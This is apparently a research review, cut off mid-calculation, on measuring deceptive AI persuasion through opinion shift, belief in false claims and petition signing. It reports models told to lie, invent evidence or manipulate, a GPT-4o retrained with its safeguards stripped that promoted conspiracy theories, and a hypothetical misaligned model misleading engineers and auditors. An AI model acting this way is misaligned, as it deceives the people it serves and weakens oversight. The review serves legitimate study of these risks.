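# Measuring deceptive persuasion by AI: opinion shift, belief in false claims, and how long the effect lasts

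## What a persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion researchers study how far AI systems can change what people think or do. In a typical experiment, a person reads a message from an AI system or chats with one, and researchers compare the person's views before and afterwards. Most of the systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tested whether they can influence political opinions, belief in conspiracy theories, purchases, business decisions and charitable donations. AI developers also run such tests on their own products. Google DeepMind released results from one with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods used.

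In a typical persuasion experiment, as described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rate how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk with an AI instructed to change their position. The score is the change in their agreement, and it is the same whether they were moved by good arguments, bad arguments or lies. If a newer model scores higher, the experiment therefore usually can't show whether it has become better at deceiving people.

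### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Authors use these words differently, but work on AI often treats them as nested categories. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as any change that someone brings about in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion is the kind that appeals openly to reason and evidence. Manipulation is the kind that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) also use persuasion as the umbrella term. They add that rational persuasion can still end in harm,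 for example when the target (the person whose opinion or belief the persuader tries to change) lacks some important information.

Manipulation is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophical accounts describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and a significant minority of philosophers doubt that any general definition will work. Guilt trips challenge the view that manipulation has to be covert, because the victim generally notices them. They also show that manipulation need not involve deception, since a chatbot can nag a smoker into quitting without saying anything false. For this reason, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

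*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, a lie that nobody believes is only attempted deception. The deceiver also doesn't have to say anything false. Philosophers call misleading someone with true statements "paltering". Bill Clinton did this when he said "there is no improper relationship", using the present tense to suggest that there never had been one. A fact-checker who checked a chatbot's sentences one at a time could therefore find them all true and miss the deception.

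The definition also requires intention, which is hard to attribute to a machine. Some researchers drop this requirement and count any output that leaves people with false beliefs. Jones and Bergen object that this lumps random errors together with falsehoods that a system produces because its instructions or rewards favour them. They use the term "strategic deception" only for the second kind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes another approach, in which Ward and colleagues replace belief with "acceptance". An agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it were certain that the claim is true, which a researcher can test by changing the agent's inputs and checking whether its behaviour changes. On their account, deception requires that the target accept a false claim while the deceiver does not act as though the claim were true.

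The philosopher Thomas Carson's looser definition of deception seems to fit persuasion experiments fairly well. Under his definition, a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, but must not believe it is true. In the encyclopedia's example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A language model that argues for whichever side its prompt assigns seems to be in much the same position as Michael.

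A finding of deception needs a false claim and a person who came to believe it. An opinion shift, meaning a change in agreement with a statement that has no agreed true answer, shows neither. If someone's agreement with "the government should build more nuclear power stations" rises from 40 to 50 out of 100, that isn't a factual mistake, and something true may have persuaded them. Someone may also come to believe an invented accident statistic without changing their opinion about nuclear power.

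*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) scored the accuracy of what models said separately from how far opinions moved. In one arm, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary prompt that asked for facts and evidence, but its persuasive effect did not rise (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, a difference that chance could explain). This is weak evidence about lying in general, since the instruction produced so little extra inaccuracy, but it does show that a model can make more false claims without getting a higher persuasion score.

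A later study by an overlapping team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had more worrying results. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so people probably took in a fair amount of false information without noticing. But the researchers still measured persuasion by participants' opinions on a policy, and did not ask them afterwards which of the individual claims they believed.

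Manipulation raises the same difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because people who changed their minds may have responded to honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. In their conversations about public policy, a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted. The number of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how many minds a model will change, and vice versa.

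### The basic experiment, step by step

The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which included experiments on political attitudes, is a good example of the standard design. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

1. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on three 0 to 100 scales. The average of the three was the first rating.
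2. Software assigned the participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group.
3. The participant held a text conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.
4. The participant answered the same three questions again.
5. The researchers compared the final ratings of people who had met a persuader with those of the control group.

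The control group in this study also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This is called an active control, and it is used because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone who gave a hasty first answer may choose a different one the second time, and explaining a belief can expose gaps in it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, examines the second possibility. In the usual version of that experiment, participants write about the evidence for their theory and then rate how strongly they believe it. The researchers added a variant in which participants gave the rating before writing, to see whether the order caused part of the measured change. They also ran a control group that had a multi-turn conversation with an AI.

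People who have just read ten paragraphs in favour of a policy can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may change their answers to match without changing their beliefs. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control conversation about a neutral topic gives people no such hint, so subtracting the control group's ratings doesn't remove the effect.

The persuasive effect is the mean final rating with the persuader minus the mean final rating in the control group, adjusted for the first rating. In symbols:

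*effect = (F₁ − F₀) − b × (I₁ − I₀)*

F₁ and F₀ are the mean final ratings in the persuaded group and the control group, and I₁ and I₀ are the same groups' mean initial ratings. The slope *b* is the average number of points by which final ratings rise for each extra point on the initial rating. Suppose the final means are 62 and 52, the initial means are 51 and 50, and *b* is 0.9. The effect is then 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 points. The formula subtracts 0.9 points because the persuaded group started out slightly more favourable. In a large experiment, random assignment makes the two initial means nearly equal, so the correction is small. Adjusting for initial ratings still makes the estimate more precise, because most of the variation in final ratings comes from what people thought beforehand. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fit a regression that makes the same adjustment. It also adjusts for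 the policy under discussion and the number of conversations the participant has already had, and allows for differences between individual persuaders and participants.

The unit is the percentage point (pp). On an opinion scale, an effect of 10 pp means that the average final rating is 10 points higher than it would have been without the persuader. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50. The average also depends on which participants are included. In the 2025 experiments, it was 9.4 pp across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who disagreed with the stance at the start, who also had more room to move. Other studies use the same unit for different measures. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' work on charitable giving, one point meant one penny of a £1 bonus. In a study of factual questions, it may mean that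 one more person in a hundred picks the wrong answer.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards with information that leaned towards one side, so their results measure how much more or less persuasive the AI was than slanted reading material. The AI looked least effective on health topics, where participants chose between two fictitious supplements. The cards on those topics, which claimed to quote reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective, which may partly explain the AI's weaker result.

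### Four choices that change the answer

Two experiments can both follow these steps and still measure quite different abilities, depending on four choices.

Persuasion experiments may measure opinions, actions such as signing a petition, or false-belief adoption, which means accepting a checkable false claim or becoming more confident in it. The format may be a single message, one conversation or a series of conversations. Researchers may collect the last rating a few seconds or several months after the persuasion attempt, and follow-up surveys let them calculate retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains in the same people. Most targets are paid online participants or students, who may be easier or harder to persuade than specialists on the topic. Some studies ask people to judge how good an argument is, but people can rate an argument highly without changing their minds.

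In an invented example, researchers test two models, A and B, in identical experiments with the same kinds of participants.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift straight after the conversation | 10 points | 8 points |
| Rise in belief in a false claim | 4 points | 9 points |
| Retention of the opinion shift after a month | 30% | 50% |
| Opinion shift left after a month | 3 points | 4 points |

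If B is the newer model, a researcher who measures opinions the same day will report that persuasion has fallen by a fifth, one who waits a month will report that it has risen by a third, and one who tests belief in the false claim will find that the effect has more than doubled. All three are right about what they measured, but only the last measured something close to deception. That researcher would also want to know whether B raises belief in true claims by 9 points. If it does, B may just be good at getting people to believe whatever it argues for, and the researcher would need to measure discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, to see whether people end up worse informed overall.

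The table also doesn't show how long the false belief lasts. The retention rates in the example describe opinions, and false beliefs may fade faster or more slowly, so we can't use those rates to conclude that 1.2 points would remain for A and 4.5 for B. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people about the false claim again.

The ranking of persuasion approaches can change with the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of prompting an AI to persuade. How well an approach changed attitudes did not predict how well it changed behaviour. In the second study, prompting the AI to provide information about the issue was among the most effective approaches for attitudes and the least effective for behaviour. The amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly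 with the change in attitudes (r = 0.85) but had no detectable relation to the change in behaviour (r = −0.16). The behaviour was political action such as signing a petition, so these results are not evidence about false beliefs, but they do show that a ranking by opinion shift may not carry over to another outcome.

### When a result matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. A persuasion result bears on it most directly when the claim is false, the person depends on the AI to judge it, and a decision follows. For example, an engineer might ask a model whether the code it has just written is safe to release, and be unable to check the code without the model's help. Jones, Wong and colleagues point out that a misaligned system of this kind can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its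 advice, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention human auditors among the people whom such a system might persuade. The model could deceive the engineer without anyone having intended it to. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, from misalignment, where for instance a system has learned to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. A shift in opinion on housing policy is weak evidence about the engineer's situation. The experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues come closer, since their questions had correct answers. When participants got no feedback on their choices, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. But the decision was only an answer to a reasoning question, and participants could work on the problem themselves, which the engineer cannot do.

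## Experiments that measure a shift in opinion

Most researchers who study AI persuasion ask people about political issues such as immigration or housing, where answers can't be marked right or wrong, and measure how far an AI shifts their opinions. Two UK studies, both with Kobi Hackenburg as first author, supply much of the evidence and together cover more than 100,000 conversations.

### What makes an AI persuasive

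Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Following the standard procedure, participants rated their opinions before and after a text conversation, and they also explained their first rating in writing. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

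The team randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. They used 19 models and 707 political issues. They chose ten of the issues by hand from opinion polls. For many of the others, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, draft two liberal and two conservative stances on each topic, then removed the unclear ones. With so many issues, the average result can't depend much on any one of them.

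Each conversation used one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points relative to the control group. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result of the eight. Two techniques from earlier research on human persuasion did worse than the simplest instructions: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Giving some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also their age, gender and party, added only 0.4 points on average.

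Training a system to persuade made more difference, at least for some models. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points for openly available models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, and by 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

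To estimate how large the effect could get, the team used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of features looked most persuasive. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed with the stance. They contained 22 checkable claims on average, compared with 5.6 across the study, and a larger share of their claims were inaccurate.

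Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a condition, and the rates differed slightly between conditions. Uneven dropout can distort an average, for example if people who find a particular AI irritating leave before giving a final rating. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

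### AI against human persuaders

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how much a skilled person could shift opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets, which compared persuaders with an active control. In the three experiments on opinions, the AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all using the facts-and-evidence instructions that had worked best in 2025.

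The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to world debating champions. The researchers chose the "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament with 1,154 workers, inviting roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which policies the study would use, picking those they expected to argue best, and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in each of these groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

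| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI conversations held in the same experiment. In that comparison, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, and coaching seems to have cut that lead by about a third. But the debaters' own scores improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

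The coaching gave debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but still lost to the AI.

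A group average could hide a few highly persuasive people, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. This gave 318 estimates, including two for each of the 43 debaters who took part both before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's effect. These estimates are partly statistical predictions that pull extreme results towards the group average, but an analysis without this adjustment led to the same conclusion.

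The comparison favors the AI in some ways. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The study shows that, in a short text chat with a stranger, current AI systems move reported opinions further than very good human persuaders do, but it doesn't show that an AI would beat a trusted friend or a family doctor.

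### Reading a shift on a 100-point scale

A person who starts at 95 on a 100-point opinion scale can rise by only 5 points, however good the arguments are. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Suppose a persuader raises everyone's rating by 15 points if the scale leaves room, and half of the participants start at 40 and half at 95. The first half rise by 15 points and the second half by 5, so the average rise is 10. A persuader twice as strong would produce an average rise of 17.5 points rather than 20.

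Ceiling effects make good persuaders look more alike than they are. They also make it risky to compare studies that use different issues, because a more popular stance leaves less room for support to rise. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support for the first round of the 2025 study.

In the 2026 data, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, but only 3.7 points for those at the 75th. A ceiling on the scale would produce this pattern, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that the lack of room to move up may partly explain the difference. People who already agree might also be less interested in further arguments, and the scale can't distinguish these explanations.

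The researchers also counted how many people changed sides, which is easier to picture than a mean. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it. The figure was between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders, and the overall gap between AI and humans was 16.5 percentage points.

But the number of people who changed sides doesn't show how far they moved. If the dividing line is at 50, a move from 48 to 52 counts as a conversion, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. Some people near the line would also cross it when asked a second time, even if nobody had tried to persuade them, so 48% probably overstates how many people the AI converted. The gap between AI and human persuaders is more reliable because both groups answered twice.

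Opinion experiments also lack a true answer to measure shifts against. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told a model to argue against each participant's starting position on a political question. For people who started between 40 and 60, they chose the direction at random, so the model tried to push some people up and others down from about the same starting point. If the question had a right answer, at most one direction could lead towards it, yet movement in either direction counts as success in a persuasion score.

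People can change their opinions a lot and still become better informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out about their own results. Whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse off depends on how accurate it is compared with what they would otherwise have heard, and a lot of ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading.

### Do the ratings reflect beliefs?

All of this assumes that people's ratings reflect what they think and not a demand effect. In the 2026 study, the purpose was probably not very hard to guess. Participants could come back for several sessions, and in the three opinion experiments they held an average of about four conversations each. Participants who had already heard several strangers argue for policies may have guessed what the next one would do. But AI's lead held in people's first sessions, which suggests that repeated participation didn't create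 it.

Researchers have several defences against demand effects, but none is complete. A control group with a neutral chat doesn't remove them. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is less vulnerable, because both argued for the same stances and participants didn't know which they would get. If people had only been trying to please the researchers, their opinions should have shifted about as much with a human debater as with an AI. To explain the difference by demand effects, a sceptic would have to argue that the AI's longer messages made the study's purpose more obvious or made people feel more obliged to give way.

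Another defence is to hide the study's purpose from participants. In the UK studies, the AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, and participants in the 2025 study learned from the consent form only that they might talk with an AI model. This probably helps less in a persuasion experiment than in other experiments, because the treatment is itself an argument for a policy.

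Researchers can also attach real consequences to the answer, for example by asking targets to give away money or sign a petition under their own name. A target who would move a slider by ten points to be polite may be less willing to do either. Bonuses for the persuaders motivate them to try, but give the target no reason to answer more honestly.

In political science generally, demand effects may be a smaller problem than critics fear. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what each experiment was meant to show. Telling them did not alter the results. Even paying participants to answer in line with the hypothesis did not consistently produce a demand effect.

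Gaurav Sood offered a less comforting explanation in a blog post, *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019). Participants may not have taken in the hypothesis they were told, in which case they couldn't adjust their answers to fit it. In most comparisons in one sample, telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could identify it afterwards by no more than 10 percentage points. If Sood is right, the finding may not carry over to a ten-minute argument with a chatbot, which is much harder to ignore than a sentence in a survey.

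It would be better to test persuasion experiments directly for demand effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) proposes deliberately inducing the effect to see how much it matters. Researchers studying AI persuasion could tell one random group that they expect people to move towards the AI's position, and tell another that they expect people to resist it. If the AI had a large effect in both groups, a wish to please could not explain much of it. A wide gap between the groups would cast doubt on results from the ordinary version of the experiment. However, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

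Hackenburg and colleagues also found that some of the AI's effect was still detectable when they contacted participants again months later, which they think politeness or inattention can't easily explain. This seems right, but most of the effect had gone by then, so we can't tell from what remained how much of the original shift was belief.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Everyone used the same chatbot, but what participants learned about it varied. Its instructions came from the 2025 UK study, as did the 60 issues, which were ones on which persuasion had worked relatively well.

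One group was told nothing about their chat partner. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, identifying the partner as an AI. The last group saw the same label and was also told the chatbot's purpose. Their card said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal this. It also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions. Everyone who saw a card had to wait at least ten seconds before continuing.

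| What participants learned | Number | Rise in agreement (points) | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 509 | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| The partner is an AI | 494 | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| The partner is an AI with instructions to persuade | 497 | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This result matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot since 2 August 2026. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. About 98% of those who saw no label said so afterwards.

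Disclosing the purpose cut the shift roughly in half. The table shows raw changes because the experiment had no group that went without persuasion. If agreement would have risen by 2 points anyway, for instance, disclosure reduced the persuasive effect by about 60%, from 10.6 points to 4.3. The difference between the groups doesn't depend on the size of that drift, and the researchers estimated it at 6.8 points after adjusting for initial opinions.

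One possible explanation for the missing 6.8 points is that people who knew the chatbot's aim looked harder for weaknesses in its arguments, and so changed their minds less. In the questionnaire, they reported more arguing back in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages and were about twice as likely to use phrases such as "not convinced" in the chat. The messages are better evidence than the questionnaire because people wrote them before giving their final opinion, and so couldn't have been justifying a rating they had already chosen.

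Participants may instead have changed what they reported rather than what they believed. Few people like to admit that a chatbot has just changed their mind, especially after a warning that it would try. The card may also have created its own demand effect. It described a concealed attempt at persuasion under the word "Important", so participants could reasonably conclude that the researchers hoped to see some caution. The extra disagreement in the chat doesn't rule this out, because people can feign scepticism there too. Most of the group also never used any of the phrases the researchers searched for.

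The result is some evidence against one simple explanation of the ordinary experiments, that people move their sliders mainly because they sense that somebody wants them to agree. If that explained the unlabelled group's 12.6-point shift, telling people outright that the chatbot wanted them to agree should have made the shift larger, or at least not smaller. Even without the label, people leaned slightly towards yes when asked whether their partner had been trying to persuade them, with an average answer of about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

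Orchinik and Rand found a similar effect in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using a more general warning. It explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48% on average. In points, the reduction was 2.1 on the 100-point scale, or about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 among people who saw no warning. The two calculations presumably give different weight to topics on which the AI did well or badly, so the 48% figure is rough.

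Two results bear on whether the warning made participants resist persuasion or only changed what they reported. In one experiment, also telling a group which direction the AI would argue in had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Trust in AI also didn't fall significantly. If participants had been pretending to be generally suspicious for the researchers' benefit, they could easily have done so by giving lower trust ratings.

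The experiment on housing policy also asked participants to choose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, one that campaigns against gentrification or one that favours mixed-use housing. This choice is harder to dismiss as politeness than a rating on a slider. But the main outcome averages the donation with four opinion ratings, so although the warning lowered that average by 1.8 points, the result doesn't show whether it changed the donations.

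Real resistance seems the more likely explanation for most of the reduction, but nobody has measured how much of it resistance explains. To do so, researchers would have to either combine the disclosure with a decision that requires participants to give something up, and analyse that decision separately, or ask the same people again much later.

Even if a smaller shift is entirely due to resistance, it isn't necessarily a better outcome. An automated system used by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated nearly all of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so their disclosure made people less responsive to mostly true information. To learn whether disclosure protects people from deception, researchers would need to compare its effects on true and false claims. Orchinik and Rand also note that warnings may work differently when the AI is changing factual beliefs.

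### From opinions to actions

Many people worry about AI persuasion because of what it might lead others to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which researchers asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. The petitions covered subjects including nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants could stop at any point, and counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign and pressed the button.

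In the first experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation behind the petition a share of their bonus that was 4.9 points larger, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity.

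The researchers also calculated the correlation, across approaches, between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects increased together in a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship. In the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

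Because the study compared only eight strategies, its correlation of 0.18 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The strategies also produced fairly similar results for signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Attitudes and actions could therefore still be moderately related, but a strong relationship can't be assumed without checking.

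The correlation also compares strategies rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that the people who signed were different from the people whose attitudes changed. An exploratory analysis provides some separate evidence that they were. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. The researchers' checks suggest that this pattern did not arise simply because strong supporters had little room to rise on the attitude scale. Another possible explanation is that persuading someone of a cause requires a different approach from getting a sympathiser to act. A person who already cares about pigs doesn't need more facts about farming, but may need somebody to ask them to sign now.

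The strategies that most increased signing fit this explanation. Having the AI help people make a concrete plan for when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and having it lead them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the AI choose among all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Giving information about the issue, which worked so well on opinions, raised it the least, by 16.2 points.

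In the final experiment of their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues applied these findings to charitable giving. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve, and compared it with 18 professional canvassers. The cause was Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 in previous years. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

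The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers, who raised them by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. Politeness is a weaker explanation here than it is for a slider rating, because people gave up money they could have kept. It can't be ruled out, because a small bonus that arrived minutes earlier is easy to give away, particularly right after talking with someone who asked for it. The experiment also provides little evidence about large or repeated donations.

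An opinion score is therefore a poor proxy for harm. A high score may come from accurate information or, to some extent, from people's wish to be agreeable, and a strategy with a low score can still change what people do. Several of the eight strategies in the petition experiment had no statistically significant effect on attitudes, yet every one of them raised signing by at least 16 points. A company that used opinion shifts to decide which of these strategies to restrict would have put the information strategy near the top of its list and passed over some that were better at getting people to act.

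Measuring actions instead of opinions would solve only part of the problem, because people can sign a petition without having come to believe anything false. To detect false beliefs, researchers need to ask people about claims that can be checked.

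## Experiments that test belief in checkable claims

Researchers can turn an opinion experiment into a test of false belief with only small changes. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) kept the chatbot conversation and the 0 to 100 scale, but asked people how confident they were that a conspiracy theory was true. Other researchers have used quiz questions, reasoning problems and news headlines. Because these claims can be checked, researchers can also measure the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive a persuader is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. A large truth advantage would be reassuring, because it would mean that an AI usually has to argue for something true to be very persuasive.

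### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that the description sounded uncertain, and the researchers kept only people whose first rating of the theory was between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. After sending up to ten messages, the participant rated the theory again.

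The comparison was fair because both chatbots talked to people who were unsure and could become either more or less convinced. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so if one chatbot had tried to talk believers out of a theory while the other tried to talk sceptics into it, the experiment would have compared different kinds of people.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. On average, belief rose by 13.7 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99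 after the chatbot described supposed classified documents and laboratory findings.

In the second experiment, 814 people talked with the ordinary GPT-4o, which was given the same instructions. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against it, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

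None of these experiments had a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, so the figures include any change that would have happened without persuasion. Because participants were randomly assigned, this drift shouldn't bias the gap between the two groups, which was 25.8 points in the first experiment. But without a control group, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the AI raising belief and how much from lowering it. If ratings would have drifted up by 2 points anyway, the AI raised belief by 11.7 points and lowered it by 14.1. There is strong evidence that GPT-4o can change people's beliefs substantially, but the finding that it was equally good in both directions holds only if there was little drift.

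The size of individual changes also differed between the groups, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory produced more small and moderate changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost entirely. People who heard arguments against their theory started at 55 on average, so they had slightly more room to fall than to rise, but that probably can't explain a twofold difference.

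Participants gave little sign of noticing that the chatbot promoting the theory was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot arguing against the theory (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with it. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

The researchers didn't establish whether each theory was false, so it's unclear how much of this persuasion was deception. They used "conspiracy theory" as a proxy for a claim with little evidence behind it, and they acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true. Participants chose their own theories, and the screening accepted loosely related ideas such as paranormal events. In the first experiment, 178 people chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Becoming more confident that officials withheld information about the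 killing is not the same mistake as becoming more confident that the earth is flat. But the effect also appeared for a less ambiguous claim. Among the 43 people who discussed the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, belief rose by 19 points in the group that heard arguments for it.

### Misleading people with true statements

The third experiment, with 818 people, added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even when the theory was false. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.8 points.

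Some of this drop came from the model not doing as it was told. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, its first reply did not do so, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In many of them the model went on to argue against the theory as it brought in accurate information. Leaving them out gives a better idea of how persuasive the honest version was when it tried. From the published averages, the rise in the remaining conversations must have been about 8 points:

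*(4.83 + 0.146 × 14.4) ÷ 0.854 ≈ 8.1*

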